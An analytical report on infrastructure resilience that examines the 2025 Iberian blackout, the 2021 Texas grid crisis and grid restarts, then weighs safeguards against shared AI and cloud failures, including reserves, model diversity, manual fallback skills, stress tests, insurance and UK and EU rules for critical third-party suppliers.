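The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by investigators appointed by ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association, describes a combination of causes. Spain's voltage limit was close to the level at which power stations disconnect. Its wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have. Operators switched shunt reactors by hand and had connected 58% of the reactor capacity by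 12:32, but could not connect the rest in time. Digital Substation adds that at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules for protection equipment.

Voltage problems started the Iberian grid's collapse and mostly stayed within the peninsula, whereas the frequency disturbance spread much further. Some commentators blamed low inertia, and *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) confirms that inertia was low, at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report's conclusion that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

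The investigators identified no causes involving AI, and apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A* notes that official reports ruled out a cyberattack. Automatic protection equipment contributed by disconnecting power stations too readily. A lack of automation also contributed, because people had to switch reactors that automatic controls could have switched much faster. Better automation, which would not have needed AI, might well have prevented the blackout.

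AI could add to voltage problems through electricity trading. In March 2025 Spain finished moving its intraday market from hourly to 15-minute trading. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente*, by Spain's energy regulator, CNMC, explains that prices now switch more often between negative and positive, which leads many power stations in an area to change their output sharply. Some companies told CNMC that sudden changes in export schedules may have made voltage less steady on the day of the April 2025 blackout. AI traders with similar forecasts could make such changes larger, though there is no evidence that they did so that day.

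The automatic disconnection from France also protected the rest of the continent by stopping the cascade at the border. In the network models, by contrast, cutting links only does harm.

### Which backups worked

Services that depended on the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed at very different speeds, mainly because some had much better backups.

| Service | Backup | What happened |
|---|---|---|
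| Air traffic control | Generators with up to four days' fuel | Control centres kept working, but managers cut air traffic capacity by 20% |
| Hospitals | Generators | Urgent care continued, and many hospitals postponed routine work |
| Mobile phones | Batteries and generators at some sites | Service varied greatly between operators |
| Card payments | Little, apart from cash | Many shops could not take cards |
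| Long-distance trains | None for most electric trains | 116 trains stopped |
| Traffic lights | Usually none | Lights went dark in many places |

The figures for air traffic control come from ENAIRE, which manages Spanish airspace, and 10minhotel's *España intenta recuperarse tras un apagón histórico* (2025). 10minhotel also reports that the stopped trains affected 30,000 to 35,000 people. Stranded passengers needed water and help getting off the trains, which added to the work of rescuers who were also dealing with failed traffic lights and patchy phone service.

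A company's own choices strongly affect how well it withstands a blackout. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, reports that when two Portuguese mobile operators lost the same grid, strong backup power greatly reduced the effects on one, while limited backups led to widespread failure at the other. A shop with its own generator could still be unable to take card payments if its terminal used the weaker network.

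At least seven people died in Spain, three of them from carbon monoxide that probably came from a home generator. A backup that keeps one service running can be dangerous when untrained people operate it.

### Texas in February 2021

In the second week of February 2021, severe cold in Texas froze equipment at gas wells, processing plants and power stations just as homes needed more heat. Early on February 15, the grid operator ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers. These power cuts further reduced the fuel supply that power stations needed to restore electricity.

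Frequency kept falling, to about 59.3 Hz, because more power stations failed while the cuts were taking effect. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, generators would have started to disconnect to prevent damage, and the whole grid could have gone down. ERCOT avoided this by cutting as much as 20,000 MW of demand.

Some of those cuts stopped electric pumps, compressors and other equipment that supplied gas to power stations. Many gas companies had not registered these sites as critical, so utilities did not know to keep them connected. With less gas, power stations produced less electricity, and utilities could not restore as many customers.

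In a hypothetical example, a grid operator cuts 1,000 MW of demand, including gas sites whose loss removes the fuel for 200 MW of generation. The operator must then cut another 200 MW, which removes the gas for another 40 MW, and so on, for a total of 1,250 MW. If each round caused half as much loss as the one before, the total would be 2,000 MW. If each caused an equal loss, the cuts would never catch up with the lost generation. Leaving gas sites connected breaks the loop and has almost no downside.

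The feedback loop between gas shortages and power cuts was not the main cause of the Texas crisis. American regulators found that freezing was the most common reason for power-station failures and that fuel supply came second. The cold had also begun to reduce gas production before the power cuts. Texas gas output dropped by almost half within a week, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

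Power cuts disrupted the water supply. Treatment plants lost electricity, and pipes froze and burst, so officials told about half the state's population to boil their water. Some hospitals lost water pressure or heat even though their generators worked. ERCOT had asked for such large cuts that many utilities could not rotate them between neighbourhoods, and some homes went without power for days.

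Cold weather, poor preparation and two industries' limited knowledge of each other's needs caused this crisis. AI played no significant part in it either.

| | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First failures | High voltage | Frozen gas and power equipment |
| People or customers without power | Nearly 60 million people | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses |
| How long the worst lasted | Less than a day | About three days of ordered cuts |
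| Known deaths | At least seven in Spain | 246 in the state's official count |

Texas had far fewer people without power than Spain but many more deaths, about two thirds of them from the cold. The comparison isn't exact, because Spain's blackout came in mild April weather and the cold in Texas would have done harm even without the outages. Still, how long people went without heat probably mattered much more than how many customers lost power.

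### Restarting a grid

Most large power stations cannot start without electricity for their pumps, fans and control systems. After a total blackout, operators can draw power from a neighbouring grid or use a "black start", in which a station starts with its own batteries or a small generator. Hydroelectric plants suit this well because they need little more than power for their controls and an open valve.

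*Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) describes four stages of a black start. Operators divide the grid into islands, each with a power station that can start by itself. That station supplies power to start others. Operators then reconnect customers in small groups, and finally synchronize the islands and join them.

Operators must reconnect customers gradually because an island has little inertia. Suppose they reconnect a town that uses 10 MW to a European island with 200 MW of generators running, and H is 4 seconds. Using the frequency formula from the earlier section on the grid, frequency at first falls by 50 × 10/(2 × 4 × 200), or about 0.3 Hz per second. It would fall about 150 times more slowly on a full grid with 30,000 MW running. Too large a drop can disconnect customers again or damage equipment, so operators who hurry may have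 to start again.

The town may also use much more than 10 MW, because fridges, heaters and water pumps that normally run at different times all switch on together after a long outage. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) lists this surge among the main difficulties of restarting local networks. It also discusses starting from local solar panels and batteries, which would help if damage to large power stations or long-distance lines made the usual method impossible.

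Spain restarted its grid mainly with its neighbours' help. ENTSO-E (2025) records that a line from France was working again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco at 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants also began black starts within an hour.

Portugal had more difficulty because its only land connections are with Spain, which had no power to spare. Portugal's grid operator requested black starts at two power stations at 12:35 and 12:43, according to PAC World, but the first attempts failed. The two power islands were not working until 16:11 and 17:26. Recovery sped up after a line from Spain came back at 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, 99.95% of Spanish demand was back, according to Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

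The head of the investigation called this recovery "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. It was probably about as good as anyone could have expected, but it depended on two neighbours that still had power and on equipment that had survived almost undamaged. In Texas, ERCOT might have had neither advantage. Its grid has only limited connections with its neighbours, and many of the power stations it had chosen for a black start had trouble that week.

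### When each repair needs the others

Spanish engineers needed working telecoms to restore the grid, but the telecoms depended on power from the grid. CNMC found problems with the remote control of substations and with communication between the grid operator, local distributors and their sites. If a distributor can't operate a substation remotely, it has to send someone there, possibly through streets with no working traffic lights.

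Suppose engineers restore 10% of a grid each hour while telecoms work, but only 5% an hour once the telecoms batteries run out, and telecoms then stay down until the whole grid is back. If the batteries last eight hours, engineers restore 80% of the grid in that time and the rest in another four hours, so the blackout lasts 12 hours. With four-hour batteries it lasts 16 hours, and with ten-hour batteries it lasts 10. Each extra hour of battery life, up to ten hours, shortens the blackout by an hour for everyone. A telecoms company that considers only its own customers when buying batteries will ignore most of this benefit.

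A draft Spanish rule, described by CNMC (2026), would require some telecoms sites to run for several hours without the grid. The head of the investigation suggested at least 24 hours. Several hours of backup would not have lasted through the 2025 blackout in the areas that waited longest for power to return.

Generators last longer than batteries, but they need fuel deliveries. Suppose 1,000 sites each have fuel for a day, and tankers can refill 20 sites an hour. If each refill also lasts a day, the tankers can keep 480 sites running, and the other 520 stop on the second day. Petrol stations and fuel depots may also need electricity to load the tankers. Most backup plans rely on the firm being able to order more fuel, which is not a reasonable assumption when everyone in the region orders it on the same day.

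An AI-run economy could add another circular dependency. Engineers who used an AI model in a distant data centre to plan the restart would need that data centre, its network connections and its login system to work during the blackout. A local copy of the model on a computer with its own power supply would avoid this. AI could also shorten a restart by comparing thousands of possible sequences and warning when the next group of customers to reconnect is too large. These benefits are plausible, but neither the Iberian nor the Texas recovery tested them.

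### Why long outages do so much more harm

A one-hour power cut rarely thaws a freezer or drains a water tower or a hospital's fuel tank. As an outage goes on, more services use up their reserves and stop, and those that stopped earlier remain down.

Suppose a city has 100 equally important services. The first can last one hour without power, the second two hours, and so on up to 100. A ten-hour blackout causes 45 hours of lost service, a 20-hour blackout causes 190, and a 40-hour blackout causes 780. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the harm. Real backup supplies don't run out so evenly, and people reduce the harm from a blackout of any given length by putting the most important services first. Portugal's grid operator, for example, restored power first to hospitals, water supply and transport, according to Enlit.

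Recovery from a blackout can take months instead of hours if equipment is physically damaged. Large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, often weigh hundreds of tonnes. Factories build most of them to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more. Utilities keep some spares and can move transformers between sites, so losing a few need not cause a long blackout. Losing dozens at once would be much more serious, because spares from one site may not fit another and the factories already have a backlog of orders.

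Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died than normal over roughly the next five months. They did not separate the effects of the power cuts from those of the storm, damaged roads and interrupted medical care, which were closely connected in practice. The island recovered with a great deal of outside help.

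Recovery time depends on what has failed. The computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage needed only a software repair, whereas a broken transformer has to be replaced. AI control would be most dangerous if a software failure could damage machinery, for example by letting equipment run beyond its limits until it burned out.

### Could disruption become catastrophe?

Most of these events were disasters for some people, and none threatened civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish a severe disaster from an irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. They argue that evidence for a severe disaster is not evidence for an irreversible collapse. Anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse has to explain how the failure spreads, why people can't stop it,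 and why survivors never recover.

The example sequence has six steps. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of happening, the chance of all six would be one in 729. But the steps may share causes. The failure that starts the disaster might also remove the means of stopping it and recovering from it. If that made the last four steps certain once the first two had happened, the chance would be one in nine. The disagreement over how likely catastrophe is depends largely on how much the steps share causes.

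David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2020 that technological progress could make the world more fragile until a collapse becomes likely. His "fragile world hypothesis" holds that growing complexity and dependence can cause this without any single dangerous invention. People who worry that AI adds to this fragility can point to the mechanisms in earlier sections, where competition removes reserve stocks, many firms use the same models, and people lose the skills to do the work themselves. A failure could then reach every region at once, leaving no undamaged neighbour to help.

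The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic about recovery. He argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even from a disaster that killed most people. He cites Hiroshima, which regained its pre-war population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, and the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people without ending its civilisation. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have books, tools and usable materials. India's blackout of July 2012 affected more than 600 million people, yet operators restored most of the power within about a day.

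These examples are only partly reassuring because each recovery had favourable conditions. Hiroshima got supplies from the rest of Japan and later from an industrial world. Medieval farmers did not need electricity, chips or fertiliser factories, and most already knew how to produce food. India's grid was largely intact. Recovery from a worldwide failure that damaged equipment could lack all three advantages at once, which has not happened in modern history.

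The pessimistic case also makes strong assumptions. A shared AI model can fail everywhere in a minute, but the failure would not normally destroy fields, roads or printed manuals. Firms can go back to an earlier version, switch to a different model or manage, though badly, without one. A collapse would last only if software stayed unusable for a long time or the failure damaged equipment faster than people could repair it. This would also have to happen in countries with very different grids, suppliers and levels of automation. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about extinction, noting that people live in many places and circumstances and that some could adapt.

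Recovery would be least certain if the industries that make replacement equipment depended on one another. Suppose an economy at full strength can build 20% of its equipment each year, while 10% of whatever equipment it has wears out. If production falls in proportion to the equipment left, an economy with 40% of its original equipment builds 8% of the original stock and loses 4%, so it recovers. If instead every factory needs a working partner in another damaged industry, production falls with the square of the equipment left. An economy with 60% of its equipment then builds 7.2% and loses 6%, so it recovers, but one with 40% builds 3.2% and loses 4%, so it shrinks further.

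The threshold in this example is 50%, but people could lower it, perhaps a great deal, by taking parts from idle equipment, repairing the most useful machines first and making simpler goods that need fewer partners. This would be harder in a society that had automated its repair work and kept few people who understood it.

On present evidence, a regional disaster lasting weeks or months is far more plausible than a permanent global collapse. Puerto Rico has already had something close to the first, while the second would require a long series of failures that nobody has observed together. But the risk could grow if neighbouring countries came to depend on the same control software. In 2025 Spain could draw power from France within eleven minutes because the French grid had disconnected in time. If the same software had failed in both countries, France might have had no power to supply.

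## Proposed safeguards and what they cost

France's spare power helped Spain recover from the 2025 blackout, although French companies had not built their power stations for that purpose. Spare capacity often benefits people who did not pay for it, so governments have a reason to make firms hold more of it than they would choose to. But every safeguard has drawbacks, and some can cause failures of their own.

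### Why two firms both go without a backup

Suppose an automated port and a railway depend on each other. In an average year, each firm's breakdowns cost it €5 million and cost the other firm €4 million. Either firm could prevent its own breakdowns with a backup system that costs €6 million a year.

| Who buys a backup | Port's yearly cost | Railway's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | €9 million | €9 million |
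| Only the port | €10 million | €5 million |
| Only the railway | €5 million | €10 million |
| Both | €6 million | €6 million |

Each firm would have to spend €6 million on a backup to save €5 million of its own losses, whatever the other firm does, so neither buys one. If both bought one, each would be €3 million a year better off. Two firms might solve this with a contract, but thousands of firms could not, especially if many don't know that they depend on one another.

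A government could require both firms to have backups. That works well here, but if the railway's backup cost €12 million and prevented only €9 million of losses, the requirement would waste €3 million a year. The government could avoid this waste by instead charging any firm without a backup a €4 million tax, equal to the harm its breakdowns do to the other firm. The port would then buy its backup and the railway would pay the tax. But the government has to estimate the harm before it can set the tax.

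A liability rule would make each firm compensate the other for the harm its own breakdowns cause. It gives both firms the same incentive as the tax, and a court has to estimate the harm only after it has happened. But a railway that expects full compensation has less reason to protect itself, for example by finding other customers. Liability also gives a weaker incentive to prevent rare disasters that cost more than the firm can pay. Suppose the €4 million a year is the average from a 1% annual chance of a €400 million loss, and the port has only €50 million to pay with. The port then expects to pay an average of €0.5 million a year, which is too little to make the backup worth buying.

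### Required buffers and strategic reserves

Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Switzerland makes companies store months' worth of fuel, staple foods and some medicines, and pays for much of this through charges on imports. Because all importers pay the charges, none can undercut the others by storing less.

Such reserves can help. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the agency's members agreed to release 182 million barrels of oil. The US Treasury estimated that releases that year lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, though the US government had itself ordered the largest release.

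Reserves can also fail through neglect. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Ontario, Canada, bought about 55 million N95 masks but let them expire before the next pandemic. Long periods without a crisis make a reserve look wasteful to governments as well as to firms. A public reserve may also encourage firms to cut their own stocks, so that it adds less protection than its size suggests.

Firms must also be free to use a required buffer. The economist Charles Goodhart illustrates this with a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver won't take him, because a local rule requires one taxi to be at the station at all times. Banks had a similar problem in 2020. Regulators encouraged them to use their capital buffers, but some seemed reluctant, partly because they worried about how investors would react. A rule for warehouses or power stations therefore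 has to state when firms may use the buffer and how long they have to rebuild it.

Nobody knows how large most buffers should be, because no one has measured a real supply chain's threshold. A regulator would have to start with a guess and adjust it after watching how far ordinary disruptions spread.

### Modular design and deliberate isolation

Engineers can also limit how far a failure spreads by dividing a system into parts that work separately. Suppose eight servers support a service, and one customer's faulty request crashes every server that receives it. If all customers share all eight servers, everyone loses the service, but if customers are divided equally among four fixed pairs of servers, only a quarter of them do.

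A better arrangement assigns each customer two of the eight servers at random. There are 28 possible pairs, so one customer in 28, or 3.6%, has the same pair as the faulty customer and loses the service completely. Another 43% lose one of their two servers and can continue on the other if it has enough capacity. Amazon calls this shuffle sharding and uses it in its internet directory service. Shuffle sharding could not prevent the AWS outage of October 2025, because every server had the same empty address entry.

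Isolation is expensive because separate systems cannot share reserves. If two grids each need 1,000 MW of spare capacity in case their largest power station fails, they need 2,000 MW between them. If they are connected, they can share 1,000 MW, which is enough unless both stations fail together. In 2021, Texas's few links to neighbouring grids limited how much power it could import. The Iberian blackout showed the value of links that disconnect quickly and can reconnect within minutes.

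For AI, isolation could mean a local copy of a model that keeps a hospital or a substation running when the internet fails. The local copy may be less capable, and its owner has to install security patches that a cloud provider would install automatically.

### Paying for different models

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so a rule requiring two vendors would give less protection than it seems to. A regulator or buyer could instead test models together and count how often they fail on the same cases.

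Suppose a firm's main model makes the wrong decision in 2% of emergencies. The firm can choose one of two other models to check it, and a person reviews every case in which the main model and the checker disagree. When both are wrong, they make the same mistake, so nobody notices. The table shows the result for 10,000 emergencies.

| Checking model | Its own errors | Errors that nobody notices | Cases a person must review |
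|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, but similar to the main model | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Less accurate, but more different | 500 | 20 | 660 |

The second model prevents 80 more mistakes, but it more than doubles the work for people, and the firm pays to run two models on every case. A second model may be worthwhile for a grid operator, but probably not for a shop deciding how many umbrellas to order.

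*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that firms sort their AI systems by how critical the service is and how easily they could replace the system. Firms would then plan a fallback for each system and track how many services depend on the same provider. This directs spending to where a failure would do the most harm, but a firm's plan can still fail if other firms are relying on the same fallback. Suppose one provider does 60% of an economy's AI work, and its rivals do the other 40% and have room for a fifth more. If the large provider fails, its rivals can take over work equal to 8% of the total, which leaves 52% undone. They could take over the most critical tenth of the large provider's work, which is 6% of the total, but only if everyone has agreed in advance whose work that is.

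### Automatic stops

Stopping an automated system, as trading halts do, gives people time to find out what is wrong, but it also interrupts everyone who depends on the system. Stopping too readily can also make a disturbance worse, as happened with Virginia's data centres and with AWS's health checks, which removed working equipment.

False alarms are a large part of the problem. Suppose a factory develops a dangerous fault on one day in 1,000, and its monitor always detects the fault but also raises a false alarm on 1% of days. Only about one alarm in eleven is then real. If an unstopped fault would do €20 million of damage to the factory's own equipment, stopping saves an average of €1.8 million per alarm. A stop costs the factory €1 million, so its owner stops every time. But if each stop also costs customers €3 million, the total cost of €4 million exceeds the savings, and the stops do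 more harm than good.

The incentive problem is reversed here, because the firm protects itself too much at other people's expense. Ride-through rules for data centres address one case. Better monitoring can also help. If false alarms fell to one day in 1,000, half of all alarms would be real, and stopping after an alarm would save €10 million on average, at a total cost of €4 million.

Designers can also make the stop less disruptive. They can cap the share of equipment that software may take out of service without a person's approval, as AWS's engineers in effect did when they switched off automatic removal. A vehicle can pull off the road before it stops, and a factory can slow down instead of halting. But a real fault then has longer to do damage.

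### Keeping people able to take over

In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants also went back to manual work, and the BBC reported that retired employees returned to help. All four companies still had equipment that people could operate and people who remembered how, but a firm that automates everything may have neither.

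In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work, so people get less practice, but leaves them the unusual cases, which need the most skill.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy, led by Krzysztof Budzyń and Marcin Romańczyk, provides some of the most direct evidence of this with modern AI. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

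The drop is large enough to worry about, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so patients or workloads may also have changed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. This suggests that something besides their skill also changed.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at flying by hand but mostly capable. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. If this holds in other jobs, a drill that practises only the physical steps would miss much of what people forget.

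Practising manual work has a modest cost. A warehouse that works by hand one day in every 21, at half its usual output, loses about 2.4% of its total output, plus the cost of training. But that may be more than a competitor's entire profit margin, so a warehouse that practises voluntarily could lose business to one that doesn't.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes that firms estimate what they would lose by automating a job before they do so. The method, developed at Santander bank's AI laboratory, scores a job from 0 to 1 on each of four risks. A person keeps the job if the score is 0.70 or more for either the loss of unwritten knowledge or the loss of the ability to do the work by hand when the automated system fails.

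The method makes managers consider drawbacks that an ordinary budget leaves out, but its results depend on judgement. Staff at the laboratory agreed on the weights themselves and tried the method on simplified versions of real jobs. In one example, loan approval has no manual fallback but still passes the test for lost resilience, with a score of about 0.61. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also include a warning for when automated tasks take up at least 80% of the working time in a process. A single human step required by regulators switches the warning off, even though the person who does that step may not know how to do the others.

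### Dividing decisions between people and machines

Some decisions must be made faster than people can make them, so keeping a person in charge of everything isn't realistic. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches four arrangements to different tasks in critical infrastructure.

| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits beforehand | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
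| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predicting repairs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring and reconfiguring services |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and priorities | Crises and disaster recovery |

The same control room might use all four at once. Sharma and Pursiainen based the proposal on reasoning about safety standards and past research, and did not test it in an experiment. They acknowledge that people under stress misjudge situations and overlook information, so handing control to a person in a crisis can replace one weakness with another.

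Approving every step can also be slow. Suppose restarting a regional grid takes 2,000 switching operations, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. One person would need almost 17 hours, and five people would need more than three. If managers press them to hurry, they may start approving everything, which gives the appearance of human control without much of the benefit. AI could group routine steps and leave the risky ones for individual approval, but people would then depend on it to identify which steps are risky.

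### Dependency maps and joint stress tests

A firm can plan for the loss of a supplier only if it knows who its suppliers are. Suppose three banks buy fraud detection from three different companies, all of which use the same AI model. Each bank's list of suppliers looks safe on its own. The shared dependence appears only when someone combines the lists and adds the suppliers' suppliers.

British regulators are starting to collect this information. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) requires banks, insurers and larger credit unions to submit a yearly register of their important outside suppliers, partly so that regulators can see where many firms share a point of failure. A complete map would also help an attacker, so whoever holds it must protect it.

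A stress test checks whether firms could keep working through a specific disaster. Firms need to be tested together, because ten firms tested separately could each pass by planning to rent the same spare computing capacity. A joint test of an AI outage would also have to include power and telecoms companies, which financial regulators do not supervise.

Stress tests can be falsely reassuring if the scenario is too mild or the test measures the wrong thing. The Belgian-French bank Dexia comfortably passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue in October. The test had concentrated on whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia ran short of cash. American tests in 2009 were more useful, partly because the government had promised to supply capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money privately. They showed that 10 of the 19 largest banks needed about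 $75 billion more capital in total.

### Incident reporting

Reports from many firms can reveal a shared fault that looks like bad luck to each of them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology failures. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. Of these, about 29% began with an outside supplier, about 10% involved cybersecurity, and two thirds caused little or no disruption.

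These numbers count reports, and a single event can produce many of them, as the Iberian blackout and the February 2025 outage of the eurozone's central payment systems both did. These clusters are the most useful part of the data for studying systemic risk, because they show which firms fail together.

Several firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority that complying with DORA had cost much more than the authority expected its own reporting rules to cost. The authority kept its estimate because nobody had supplied new figures, but it merged three planned reports on each incident into one form. British firms don't have to report near misses. This saves them work, but regulators lose some of the best evidence about rare disasters, since a system may come close to failure many times before it fails. American aviation collects such evidence through a confidential programme that NASA has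 run since 1976. Regulators usually waive penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

AI can also fail without anyone noticing, so the failure goes unreported. Shelby calls this silent degradation. A credit model may keep answering on time while its decisions get worse, because the lender's customers have changed or the supplier has altered the model. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 3% to 8% for 30 days, it makes 15,000 extra wrong decisions, yet its monitoring shows no downtime. A one-day outage that only delayed 10,000 decisions would be far more likely to be reported. Firms could set a maximum error rate as well as a maximum outage, but they would need to check some decisions against later outcomes, which can take years for a mortgage.

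### Liability and insurance

Courts often refuse to make a firm pay for all the disruption it causes. In the 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steelworks for about 14 hours. The court awarded the owner £768 for the metal in the furnace, but nothing for the four other batches the owner could not melt. Many courts limit claims for purely financial loss because one cut cable or software fault could otherwise lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people.

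Software contracts usually limit the supplier's liability too, often to roughly what the customer has paid. Delta Air Lines says it lost about $500 million in the CrowdStrike outage and sued CrowdStrike for gross negligence. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed much of the case to proceed. If suppliers had to cover such losses in full, they would test more carefully but also charge more. Small suppliers might leave the market, making it more concentrated.

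Insurers can spread losses and reward careful firms with lower premiums, but insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing €10 million. Average claims are €100 million a year whether the losses are independent or all happen together, but the insurer needs much larger reserves if they happen together. The table assumes that investors want 8% a year on the capital they provide beyond the average claims.

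| | Firms fail independently | All firms fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | €100 million | €100 million |
| Money needed for a very bad year | €210 million | €10 billion |
| Yearly premium per firm | About €109,000 | About €892,000 |

In the second column, each firm pays almost nine times its average loss, so many would go without insurance. Reinsurers and investors may accept a lower return if the risk is unrelated to their other investments. But a failure that stopped much of the economy would also lower share prices, so investors would lose money on both the insurance and their shares.

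Insurers have coped with the shared failures seen so far. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10–20% of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Cyber insurers collect about $15 billion a year in premiums worldwide, so they can absorb an event of that size but not a much larger one. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has described a hypothetical attack on payment systems that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Insurers protect themselves by excluding the worst cases. Many cyber policies do not cover failures of the power grid or the internet, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

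Governments could cover losses above a certain level, as the United States does for terrorism. This would make insurance cheaper but could encourage firms to take more risk, unless the government charged them for the cover. In the American nuclear power industry, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. AI developers could form a similar pool, though a few companies that use similar methods might all need to claim from it in the same year.

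### Laws that reach shared suppliers

Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left them to manage their suppliers. This works badly when hundreds of banks use the same cloud company, because no single bank can see the whole risk or has the bargaining power to reduce it. Britain and the EU now supervise some suppliers directly.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), a designated company must map what its critical services depend on, test those services against severe but plausible scenarios, report serious incidents and set a maximum tolerable level of disruption. It must also send regulators a self-assessment within three months and then every year. The regulators can investigate, make rules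 and order the company to act or to stop doing something.

The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations of critical third parties, which took effect on July 13, 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports five more in November. The EU designated 19 companies under DORA in November 2025, and PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* lists them all.

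| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Companies designated by early December 2026 | 9 | 19 |
| Cloud companies | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | The same four, and others such as IBM |
| Other examples | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Form3 | Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, SAP |
| Companies that only develop AI | None | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore outside both regimes. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects an AI firm to join the EU list "sooner rather than later". Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were interested in joining but gave no date. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government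 may need to designate specific AI firms.

Until then, regulators can influence AI developers mainly through their customers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that a statement by EU regulators in July 2026 set expectations for financial firms that use advanced AI but placed no new legal duties on the developers. A large bank may be able to insist on a contract that guarantees backup and audit rights, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

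Designation also leaves gaps in the oversight of the companies it covers. British oversight applies only to services that are critical to finance, so designating Google Cloud or Microsoft does not bring every AI product they sell under supervision. Many of the suppliers are American, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report doubts about how much control EU regulators have over them in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. British and EU authorities made a non-binding agreement in January 2026 to share information and coordinate their work. However, EU inspectors would need a supplier's consent to visit its British premises, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*.

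Some penalties are more credible than others. Under DORA, a designated supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue each day for up to six months. For a supplier with €200 billion in annual sales, that is at most about €5.5 million a day, or €1 billion in all. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the supplier. But if hundreds of banks depend on it, making them stop quickly could cause the kind of disruption the law is meant to prevent.

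It is too early to judge whether either regime reduces failures. Reuters reports that a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and that a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours in November. Both companies were already on the EU's list. The rules cannot prevent every outage, so a fair test would compare how well financial firms kept serving customers during outages before and after the rules took effect.

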